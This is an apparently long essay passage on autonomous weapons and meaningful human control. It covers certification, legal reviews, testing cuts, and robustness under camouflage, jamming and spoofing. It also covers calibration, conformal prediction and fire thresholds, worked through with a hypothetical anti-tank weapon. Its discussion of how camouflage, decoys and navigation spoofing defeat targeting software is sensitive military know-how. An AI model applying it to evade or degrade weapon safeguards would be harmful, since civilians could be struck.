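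The proposal has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that the target is legitimate and specifies the conditions under which it remains legitimate. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the military must prove through rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement significantly better than people in similar circumstances. They must also protect the weapon against hacking. Cummings would end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

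Cummings thinks Tomahawk cruise missiles already meet this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019, however, Cummings judged that no weapon relying on machine learning could meet it against moving targets. Image classifiers of the time could recognise a school bus in a normal position but misidentified it in unusual ones. If autonomous weapons proved better than people, Cummings thinks armies would be obliged to use them.

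Certification also needs agreed rules. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations. They found that most existing standards barely addressed autonomy and uncertainty, if at all, and the international committee responsible for robotics standards excludes military applications. Cummings acknowledges that engineers did not know how to test such systems for possible errors and that the international standards did not yet exist.

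A certificate could give a commander much of the knowledge that meaningful control requires, especially if it states separate failure rates for tanks and harvesters, the terrain where testers measured them, and the training that operators need. But it gives the commander no further influence over the attack, and it would remain valid even if refugees entered the valley after the weapon was released. Certification is therefore more convincing as a condition of control than as a replacement for it.

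### Legal reviews

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, after which the disarmament organisation is named, already imposes a similar requirement. States that develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists this duty alongside distinction, proportionality and precautions among the rules that defence organisations must follow when they use AI.

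To judge the anti-tank weapon against the rule of distinction, reviewers need to know how often it strikes protected people and objects, which a general accuracy score does not show. The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a conditional answer, so reviewers could find the weapon lawful in an empty desert but forbid its use on farmland during the harvest. Wood's account of reliability requires this kind of judgement.

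In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) calls stronger reviews the easiest way to improve compliance with the law. Conroy, who wrote *Meaningful Human Command* under the name Devitt, also wants test scenarios to include factors that matter in the law of war. In the valley, these would include harvesters, refugees on the road and a crew climbing out of its tank. Conroy thinks engineers can make weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and gives Phalanx as an example.

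Article 36 sets no failure rate, leaves each state to review its own weapons, and does not require it to publish the result. A review limited to autonomous weapons would also miss the dangers of decision-support software. Conn and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that such software may greatly increase civilian deaths even though a person formally makes the decision.

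### Who checks the tests

Reviewers and commanders can be no better informed than the testers. In the United States, an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of whether weapons are ready for combat. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by saying that redundant and non-essential functions hindered rapid deployment of the best systems.

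The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that it had 45 by January 2026, and that its list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. Staff told the GAO that they now had to assess weapons outside their expertise, and that losing specialists made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Breaking Defense reports that one of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that an autonomous weapon may face.

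Weapons on a fast-track route to service get even less independent scrutiny. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The testing office has also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The armed services still test their weapons, and the GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but fewer outsiders now check the results of a service that wants its weapon approved.

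In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials responsible for ten military AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Testing is meant to find risks, so these reports are not alarming in themselves, and ten projects out of more than 300 may not be typical. More worrying, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

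Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". Soldiers can die because of delays, but testing the anti-tank weapon on 358 passes by a harvester would delay it by weeks, not years. Monitoring after deployment matters as much as this testing, because if a later software update made the weapon worse at recognising harvesters, the original test report would still show a perfect record.

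## Does reliability hold when conditions change or an enemy interferes?

A weapon that lets 358 harvesters pass on a test range without firing has a good record on that range. The record predicts how it will behave in the valley only if the valley resembles the range, and in war it often won't. Weather, ground and traffic change, and the enemy deliberately changes other things to find what makes the weapon fail.

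Deliberate interference is harder to allow for, because a failure rate is an average. A weapon that fails in one situation out of 1,000 will rarely fail if situations come up by chance, but an enemy who discovers that one situation and can recreate it may cause the failure every time.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen argues that AI-equipped drones tested in peacetime are not robust enough for war. He compares them with self-driving cars, which companies tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona. Driverless taxis have since become routine in several American cities, which weakens the comparison. But hardly anyone tries to make those taxis crash, so their success does not show that drones would be reliable against an enemy.

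### From the test range to the valley

Weather and terrain affect each type of sensor differently. Wet soil changes how vibrations travel, while fog, snow and darkness weaken cameras and infrared sensors. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report based on dozens of interviews, concludes that automatic target recognition performs well in controlled conditions but less well in combat.

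Sensors also wear out. If a microphone slowly loses its sensitivity to high notes, the fault is harder to detect than a blockage of mud, because the microphone still produces a plausible signal. With the high notes weakened, a harvester might sound more like a tank.

The third change is the most dangerous for farmers. A simple classifier assigns whatever it detects to one of the categories its designers gave it. If they trained it on wheeled combine harvesters and the valley's farmers harvest beet with heavy tracked machines, "tank" may be the closest match. The weapon will then fire unless it can detect that the object is unfamiliar.

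### How much accuracy a change can cost

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured the effect of camouflage. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, all without camouflage, and tested it on real photographs of seven of those kinds. They then used an image-editing model to add camouflage to some of the training photographs and trained the detector again. Each score is out of 100 and averaged over three training runs. It depends on both naming the vehicle correctly and marking its position accurately, so it is not the percentage of vehicles recognised.

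| Test photographs | Number | Trained on plain vehicles | Trained with artificial camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 69.9 |

Camouflage lowered the detector's score by about 30 points, and the extra training recovered a little less than half of that. The training did not help with multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from infrared sensors as well as cameras, apparently because the editing model had learned little about what such covers look like. Stein and colleagues adapted the model using 14 pairs of images and added more of its pictures to the training set, which raised the score for these covers to 79.8. But the score for all camouflage then fell to 64.9, so training for one kind of camouflage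 made the detector worse at handling others.

The test sets are small, and Stein and colleagues tried only one detector. Most of their photographs were close-ups that showed the vehicle clearly, so the difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. Telling them apart matters in a war where one army drives Leopard 2 tanks and the other drives T-90s, both of which were in the test. But none of the vehicles was civilian, so the scores do not show whether any of these changes would put farmers in more danger.

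An army cannot rely on a bigger model to stay accurate when conditions change. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared systems that find landmines in pictures taken by drones and ground robots. The systems ranked differently on unfamiliar terrain than on terrain like that in their training pictures, and larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. An army that chooses the system that scores best on its own test range may therefore miss one that works better elsewhere. CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned pictures, withstands some changes better than conventional classifiers, but *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) cites studies in which deliberate disturbances still reduced its performance significantly.

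### Jamming and deception

Jamming drowns out a radio signal, and spoofing substitutes a false one. Either can cut a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation. The anti-tank weapon has no radio link to lose. But if a flying version used satellite signals to stay inside its permitted area, a false signal could lead it to the next valley while its software still showed it inside that area. The area limit is only as robust as the navigation. A time limit set by an onboard clock is much harder to interfere with from outside.

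According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Ukraine's government describes drones that navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite pictures. These drones don't need a radio signal to find their position, but they depend on the landscape, which snow or shelling can change.

Robustness against jamming can also go out of date. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming disrupted its communications in Ukraine. CSIS reports that Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than thirty times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a drone that could cope with jamming. Russia has adapted too, and its guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according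 to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). A hit rate measured under last year's jamming may therefore overstate or understate a weapon's current accuracy.

Both armies in Ukraine also deploy decoys, such as inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. Researchers have designed camouflage to defeat recognition software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that such camouflage kept working when the vehicles appeared in new places, weather and seasons. The tests used edited photographs, so real mud and shadows might weaken the effect. Still, a commander cannot assume that the camouflage will stop working when the weather changes.

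Camouflage usually causes the weapon to miss tanks, and a decoy wastes a shot. These failures mainly hurt the army using the weapon, but its reaction can endanger farmers. If too many camouflaged tanks get through, someone may lower the threshold for firing, and the weapon will then attack more harvesters as well. An enemy can also endanger people in a farmhouse by putting a decoy beside it.

### What drones in Ukraine show

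The best battlefield evidence on robustness concerns automatic terminal guidance, which steers a drone through the last part of its flight. The software stores an image of the target and keeps the drone locked onto it, even if the target moves (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot selected an old car on a dirt road and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. This drone's computer takes over for the last 500 metres, where jammers near the target might otherwise cut the pilot's connection to it.

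CSIS reports that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but some of the companies sell the equipment, and CSIS doesn't say how many flights the figures are based on. A strike counts as successful if the drone hits within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so it would only roughly double their success rate.

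A pilot with Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting the unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles on uneven ground. Trench Art reports that after the early trials, Ukraine adopted the technology on a large scale for short-range drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Even without exact figures, this is good evidence that automatic steering can withstand jamming that defeats a human pilot.

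A person had already picked the target in these attacks, so they are not evidence that automatic *selection* is robust. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has expressed deep concern about reports that fully autonomous Russian drones killed three civilians. That account comes from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026). Neither source gives an error rate, which would require knowing what else the drones encountered and left alone.

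### Remedies and their guarantees

The most common remedy is broader training data, either collected in more places and kinds of weather or generated artificially. This often helps, as it did against foliage and netting, but it doesn't guarantee reliability. Testers still have to measure how well the system performs, and they can do that only under conditions they know about.

A second remedy is to combine several kinds of sensor. Suppose each of the anti-tank weapon's three sensors mistakes a harvester for a tank one time in ten, and the weapon fires only if all three detect a tank. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about the same harvester one time in 1,000. But a harvester that fools one sensor is more likely to fool the others. If one harvester in fifty resembles a tank closely enough to fool all three, the weapon attacks at least twenty times as many harvesters as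 it would if the errors were independent.

The rule for combining sensors also determines who benefits. When all three must identify a target before the weapon attacks, an enemy can save a tank by deceiving any one of them, but a farmer is safe unless all three are wrong. When one sensor is enough to trigger an attack, the tank is harder to hide and the farmer is in more danger. More sensors therefore do not make a weapon more robust against both missed targets and mistaken attacks.

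In *formal verification*, engineers state a requirement mathematically and prove that the software meets it for every input the requirement covers. They could prove, for example, that the software never sends a firing signal after the timer reaches one hour. The proof assumes that the clock and the hardware work as described. Formal verification suits such limits because engineers can state them exactly. Nobody can define a harvester exactly in terms of radar echoes and vibrations, so nobody can prove that the weapon will recognise every one.

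For recognition, engineers can prove something narrower, that small changes to an input will not alter the answer. One method is *randomized smoothing*. To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each point. The method makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every number, classifies each copy and adopts the most common answer. A slight change to the original picture shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change many of their votes. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the winning answer stays the same for any change smaller than

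R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here:

- R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution.
- pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. Since engineers can only estimate it from a sample of copies, they use a cautious low value.
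- pB is the probability of the next most common answer, for which they use a cautious high value.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 in 90% of cases.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

A radius of 0.64 allows only a very small change. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains about 150,000 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, they can all change at once by about 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. A leaf that covered 100 pixels and changed each of their three colour values by 0.5 would produce a change of √(300 × 0.5²), or about 8.7, more than thirteen times the radius. The guarantee covers faint noise in the sensor, but not the leaf or a net over the whole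 vehicle.

The method also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If nine out of ten noisy copies of a beet harvester image are classified as "tank", the method certifies "tank". The guarantee for one input covers only small changes to it, so it doesn't extend to a kind of vehicle that the designers never considered.

Within these limits, the results have improved. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, against changes of size up to 0.5. By 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had reached 71%. Adding more noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. No such certificate covers battlefield conditions as a whole. *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*, a position paper from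 the German defence research group Fraunhofer VVS, found that the field had not defined AI-specific test procedures to confirm that a system is predictable.

### One error in a thousand weapons

Unlike soldiers, identical copies of a weapon all make the same mistake when given the same input. Suppose an army releases 1,000 weapons in one morning, each with a 1% chance of attacking a harvester. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about ten such attacks and will very rarely see more than twenty. But suppose the errors all come from one cause, such as a frost that makes the ground ring like metal, and this happens on 1% of mornings. The average is still ten, but all 1,000 weapons attack harvesters on one morning in 100 and none do on the rest.

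A long record without incidents would be poor evidence that a fleet of autonomous weapons is safe. An enemy who finds one weakness can exploit it in every copy of the weapon.

An army can reduce this risk by mixing weapons whose software comes from different teams and different data, although the teams may overlook the same things. It can also release a few weapons first and inspect what they hit before sending the rest. In the frost example, this would limit the damage to a few harvesters, but it takes time, and someone has to be able to reach the valley.

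Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every copy. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, covers about 20,000 square kilometres. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then update all the stations remotely. The same update could spread a new error to every station. Zvook only issues warnings, so an error there might cause a false alarm or a missed drone. In an anti-tank weapon, an error could cause every copy to attack farm machines such as beet harvesters.

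### Learning in the field

Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models because an army that never updates its software will fall behind an enemy that changes its camouflage. But retraining can invalidate earlier test results, because the new model may be worse at something the old one did well, as happened in the camouflage experiment.

If the retraining happens at a base, the army can test the new version before anyone uses it. Engineers can run recordings of every harvester from earlier trials through the new software, perhaps overnight, and block the update if it misclassifies more of them than the old version did. This test catches updates that break something that worked, but it doesn't show how the software handles a vehicle nobody has recorded, and it cannot fully replace fresh trials.

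A weapon that changes its own software during a mission allows no such check. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, can continue while the weapon is in use. Hua accepts that this makes a weapon hard to predict, but warns that requiring human approval in every case could rule out a future way to reduce civilian deaths. A learning weapon might adapt to conditions its designers never foresaw, and designers might be able to program it to minimise harm to civilians.

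A machine can learn to spare farmers only if it gets feedback when it has hit one. After the anti-tank weapon fires, nobody may reach the wreck for days. A system that counted each shot at a presumed tank as a success would learn to repeat its mistakes. Getting better information may mean experimenting on people. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, believes that Russia sent about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their optical guidance, and that it used civilians' footage to assess the damage. For now, an army that wants to rely on its test results should freeze the software before release and limit learning to the time between missions.

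### What a commander needs to know

A claim that a weapon is robust helps the commander in the valley only if it specifies which changes it covers, how large they may be, and how often the weapon still goes wrong within those bounds. It should also give the software version and the date, since both the weapon and the enemy's methods change.

The test report for the anti-tank weapon might state that version 3 attacks fewer than one in 100 wheeled combine harvesters, at 95% confidence, on dry ground or after up to 20 millimetres of rain, with all three sensors working. It might add that the rate rises to one in 20 when one microphone fails, and that nobody has tested the weapon on frozen ground, against recorded engine noise, or with tracked farm machines. The commander can then check the forecast for frost and send someone to find out whether the valley's beet farmers use tracked machines.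 If they do, the commander has no error rate to rely on and should choose another weapon or keep those farmers out of the valley.

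## Can the machine tell what information it lacks?

A commander can check the test report before launch, but after the aircraft releases the anti-tank weapon, only the weapon's software can detect a problem. If a tracked beet harvester then drives into the area, the driver's life depends on whether the software detects that it lacks the information it needs.

It may lack information in four ways, some much easier for software to detect than others:

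- A *missing reading* is data that the weapon expects and doesn't get. Mud blocks a microphone, and no sound data arrive.
- *Stale information* was correct when someone collected it. A patrol found the fields empty, but that was two hours ago.
- An *unfamiliar object* belongs to no category that the weapon has learned. The sensors work and the readings are fresh, but they come from a beet harvester.
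- An *unregistered fact* makes no difference to any of the weapon's sensors. The two governments agreed a ceasefire at noon, or a tank's crew intends to surrender.

False data are a separate danger because they don't look like missing data. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a building. An enemy has taken over the tank's data feed and made it show civilians outside. Civilians really are outside, so the soldier is right that they are there, but only by luck, since the feed would have shown them anyway. A weapon that received such a feed would register its data as complete, recent and familiar.

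### Missing and stale data

A missing reading is the easiest gap to handle. Koch, a scientist at the German defence research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, works on *information fusion*, which combines data from several sources into one picture. Koch's paper *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems* assumes that sensor data are never complete or fully accurate, but Koch thinks people can still act responsibly on them if a statistical model describes the imperfections.

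Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose the weapon starts from odds of one tank to five farm vehicles. Each of its three sensors then returns a reading that is ten times as likely to come from a tank as from a farm vehicle. If the sensors err independently, the odds become

(1/5) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 200 to 1,

or 99.5% confidence that the object is a tank. Without the microphones, only two factors of ten remain. The odds are 20 to 1, and confidence falls to 95%. A weapon that needs 99% to fire would hold its fire.

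This works only if the software treats the sound data as missing. If it fills the gap with the average sound of earlier tanks, it adds evidence that nobody collected.

Koch also wants systems to detect their own blind spots and show users what remains unclear. In *Information Fusion for Defence*, Koch (2024) applies this to a planned European combat aircraft system, whose picture of the situation should include its own limitations. An off-the-loop weapon has no user to read such a picture, so its software must also act on the limitations it detects.

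To judge whether its information is out of date, the weapon needs a clock and an estimate of how fast things change. If farm vehicles arrive at the assumed average of 0.1 an hour, the chance that none has entered since the patrol's report is 95% after half an hour and 82% after two hours. The weapon could disarm itself when the chance falls below a set level. But people supplied the estimate, and the clock cannot detect whether traffic has since increased.

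### What a confidence figure means

A system is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, testers collect the objects that the weapon classified as tanks with about 90% confidence and count how many were tanks. If only 700 out of 1,000 were, the weapon is overconfident. Engineers can rescale its output to show 70% in such cases, which makes the confidence figure more accurate but does not make the weapon better at recognizing tanks.

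Software can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which vehicles are tanks. If half the vehicles in a valley are tanks, software that gives every vehicle a 50% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing a target.

Calibration also depends on where testers measured it. If engineers calibrate a sensor in a setting where half the objects are tanks, and the army uses it where only one in 100 is, an alarm reported at 99% confidence may be wrong half the time, even though no part has failed.

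A figure of 50% may also have two different causes, *noise* and *ignorance*. Noise means the readings are too poor to settle the question. For example, a tank and a harvester behind the same hill may sound identical, and more training would not help the software tell them apart. Ignorance means the readings are clear but the software has not learned what they indicate.

Engineers can try to separate the two by training several classifiers and comparing their answers. If each gives a 50% chance of a tank, the cause is probably noise. If one gives 99% and another 1%, they have learned different things from their training, and neither deserves trust. Entropy, which Douer and Meyer used to measure the operator's contribution, gives this a number:

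ignorance = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answers.

Whether both classifiers answer 50% or one answers 99% and the other 1%, the average answer is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. In the first case, each answer also has an entropy of 1 bit, so ignorance is 0. In the second, each answer has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so ignorance is 0.92 bits.

The method fails when the classifiers share a blind spot. If engineers trained them all on the same wheeled harvesters, they might all give a beet harvester a 99% probability of being a tank, and the formula would then calculate zero ignorance.

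### A guarantee that holds on average

*Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's confidence into a list of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the correct one. Engineers set aside, say, 999 objects they did not use in training. For each object, they score how badly the correct label fits, for example as one minus the classifier's confidence in that label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th as the cutoff. For a new object, the software lists every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

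If the new object comes from the same mix of objects and conditions as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The score therefore falls within the first 990 places at least 99% of the time, and whenever it does, the list includes the correct label. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces longer lists. A cautiously designed weapon would fire only when "tank" is the only label on the list.

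The guarantee is an average over all objects, however, and the average can hide a very high error rate among the rare ones. Suppose 98% of the objects are tanks and 2% are tractors:

| Object | Number | Correct label on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 9,800 | 9,790 | 99.9% |
| Tractors | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

The list leaves out "tractor" for 90 tractors. If it contains only "tank" in those cases, the weapon fires at 45% of the tractors it encounters while meeting its 99% guarantee exactly.

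Engineers can fix this by calculating a separate cutoff for each type of object. For a 99% guarantee on tractors, they need at least 99 tractors that they did not use in training. With fewer, the software has to keep "tractor" on every list, and the weapon never fires. That is safe, but an army would be tempted to switch the check off. Separate cutoffs still don't protect the driver of a beet harvester if the data included no beet harvesters.

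### Detecting the unfamiliar

Many systems flag an object as unfamiliar if the classifier is unsure about it, or if the object's *features* (the internal measurements the classifier computes) are far from those of the training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither check tests for unfamiliarity. A classifier that has learned only to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to resemble a truck on the features that separate the two vehicles. The classifier may also be unsure about a familiar vehicle that is half hidden by a hedge.

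In one demonstration, a classifier trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A detector based on the distance between features scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so their features overlapped. The anti-tank weapon would make the equivalent mistake if it learned only the features that separate tanks from wheeled vehicles.

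Li and colleagues also tested how much better such detectors could get. Using larger models trained on ImageNet, they gave a separate detector examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which no weapon would have. It still could not separate the hardest sets cleanly. Selecting the most useful features improved detection by more than ten points on average, but the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar picture made detection of other kinds worse. They conclude that combining several classifiers, using bigger models or training on sample outliers doesn't remove the underlying problem. Detectors may well catch objects that look nothing like a tank, but a beet harvester is more dangerous because it resembles one.

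Theoretical results explain why no detector can catch everything. Some detectors reduce each object to a single score. Unless that score identifies the object completely, some population of unfamiliar objects will produce exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar ones. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar objects would then flag only 5% of the unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends this earlier result by showing that several different unfamiliar populations can also be indistinguishable from one another. Using more scores narrows the problem, but the argument applies to any summary that discards information.

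The second result concerns detectors that adjust themselves to changing conditions without anyone identifying the objects. Suppose a detector normally flags the strangest 5% of vehicles, and one day 145 out of 1,000 exceed its cutoff instead of 50. Rain may have made familiar vehicles give stranger readings. Or 100 beet harvesters may have arrived, all resembling the strangest familiar vehicles, while 45 of the other 900 exceed the cutoff as usual. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that two such situations can produce identical data, so someone has to inspect a few of the 145 to tell which has occurred. If the harvesters are real but the software assumes rain and raises its cutoff until it flags only 50 vehicles, it will miss about two-thirds of the harvesters.

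Evidence is mixed on whether a large language model, which has learned about far more kinds of vehicle than the weapon's classifier, would be a better judge of what is unfamiliar. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly, though these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions that lacked necessary details, rested on false premises or had no known answer. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer such questions. Newer models may do better, but both studies used written questions, which are a poor guide to radar and vibration data. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach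 Us* (2026), from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because it cannot reliably verify its own output.

### Facts outside the sensors

A weapon without a radio cannot receive news of a ceasefire, however well calibrated it is. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) gives a short proof of a more general limit, which applies to any narrow system that must either act on a case or pass it to someone else. If two groups of cases look identical in the data available to the system, it acts on both at the same rate.

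Suppose some tank crews keep their engines running while they prepare to surrender. The weapon's radar, microphones and vibration sensors pick up the same signals as they would from a crew that was fighting. If the weapon attacks 90% of the fighting tanks, it will also attack 90% of the surrendering ones. Raising the confidence threshold would spare the same share of each group. Telling the software that one crew in twenty surrenders wouldn't help either, because that doesn't identify which one.

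The limit applies only while the two groups look identical. A crew that switches off its engine changes the readings, and a camera could detect open hatches. Qian concludes that a detector must receive information that the rest of the system lacks. This requirement also makes training difficult, because designers need many recorded cases in which the weapon should hold fire, including surrenders, but an army that avoids wrongly firing in such cases produces few recordings of those mistakes.

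Radio can help a weapon respond to a ceasefire, which no sensor could detect. Headquarters sends a coded message every ten minutes to confirm that the order stands, and the weapon disarms if a message fails to arrive. Software can easily detect a missing message. The enemy can jam the signal, but that also disarms the weapon, so it puts farmers at no greater risk.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a wrongful strike costs 100 units and holding fire costs 1. If the weapon's confidence that the object is a tank is *p*, the expected cost of firing is 100(1 − *p*). Firing is worthwhile only if this is less than 1:

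100(1 − *p*) < 1, so *p* > 0.99.

The weapon should fire only when its confidence exceeds one minus the ratio of the harm of holding fire to the harm of a wrongful strike. If a wrongful strike is 100 times as harmful as holding fire, the threshold is 99%. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that the confidence figure is accurate. If the weapon is right only 95% of the time when it reports 99%, each such shot has an expected cost of 5, five times the cost of holding fire. With the sensor in the valley where one object in 100 is a tank, the expected cost of firing on an alarm is about 51. To choose a threshold, weapons designers therefore need both the cost figures and test results from the highest confidence levels, where the weapon would fire.

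Qian traces the rule to C. K. Chow, who worked out in the 1950s when a machine should decline to classify something. Qian concludes that engineers should not fix the threshold permanently in the design, because it should change with the stakes.

But the figures of 100 and 1 are a moral judgment that someone has to make. Engineers can measure how often the weapon confuses a harvester with a tank, but not how many missed tanks are worth one farmer's life. The law doesn't supply these figures either. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, but it doesn't say how much doubt is enough.

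If the choice is left entirely to commanders, one under pressure might rate the harm of missing a tank at 10 units instead of 1. That would lower the threshold from 99% to 90% without anyone lowering the value placed on the farmer. A rule that only stopped commanders from lowering the value of a civilian life would not prevent this. It would be better for the government, with legal advice, to set a minimum threshold for each type of mission, which commanders could raise but not lower. The farmers would still have no say, so the government has good reason to publish the minimum.

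### After the weapon detects a gap

Detecting a gap protects no one unless the weapon responds to it. The best response depends on what is missing and on how much delay the army can afford:

| Response | When it helps | Price in the valley | Price under missile attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Whenever the weapon detects a gap | A tank may pass | A missile may hit |
| Gather more data | A sensor recovers or the object comes closer | Delay, and perhaps a lost target | Seconds the crew may not have |
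| Ask a person | The person has separate information | A radio link and someone's attention | The answer may come too late |
| Return | A flying weapon loses its link or position | The mission, and a risk to those who recover it | The defended area loses cover |
| Deactivate | Information is too old or a vital part fails | The attack, and a charge left in the field | The defence shuts down |

Returning is a better option for a drone than for the anti-tank weapon, which cannot leave the valley. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target with its own camera software, a human operator and outside intelligence. If only the camera is left, the drone may not have enough justification to strike and may have to withdraw. An enemy who learns this can protect a target by jamming the link. The army might accept that risk when attacking a column of tanks, but if the drone has to protect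 a convoy, its withdrawal would leave people undefended.

Missile defence changes the arithmetic, because the cost of holding fire can exceed the cost of a wrongful shot. Holding fire does harm only if the object really is a missile. Let *W* be the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft and *H* the cost of letting a missile through. Firing is then worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pH*, which gives

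*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*).

If losing an aircraft counts as a loss of 100 and losing a ship with its crew counts as 1,000, the system should fire whenever the probability that an object is hostile exceeds about 9%, even if the object is probably friendly. This may be the right choice for the ship, but abstention then offers the pilot almost no protection. The pilot's safety depends on better identification or on keeping friendly aircraft out of the area.

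The formula also treats the decision as final, but a crew can often wait a little. If the Patriot crew in 2003 had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado. Even in an emergency, a system should therefore keep gathering data until the last moment an interceptor could still succeed. That moment depends on speed and distance, which radar measures well.

### Which uncertainty may remain?

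No set of checks removes all uncertainty. Like Wood, the philosopher Miracchi accepts in *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) that control does not require removing it all. She defines meaningful human control as the elimination of *impermissible* uncertainty. The definition does not specify which weapons meet it, so engineers, lawyers and ethicists would have to work out together which uncertainties matter for each weapon and setting.

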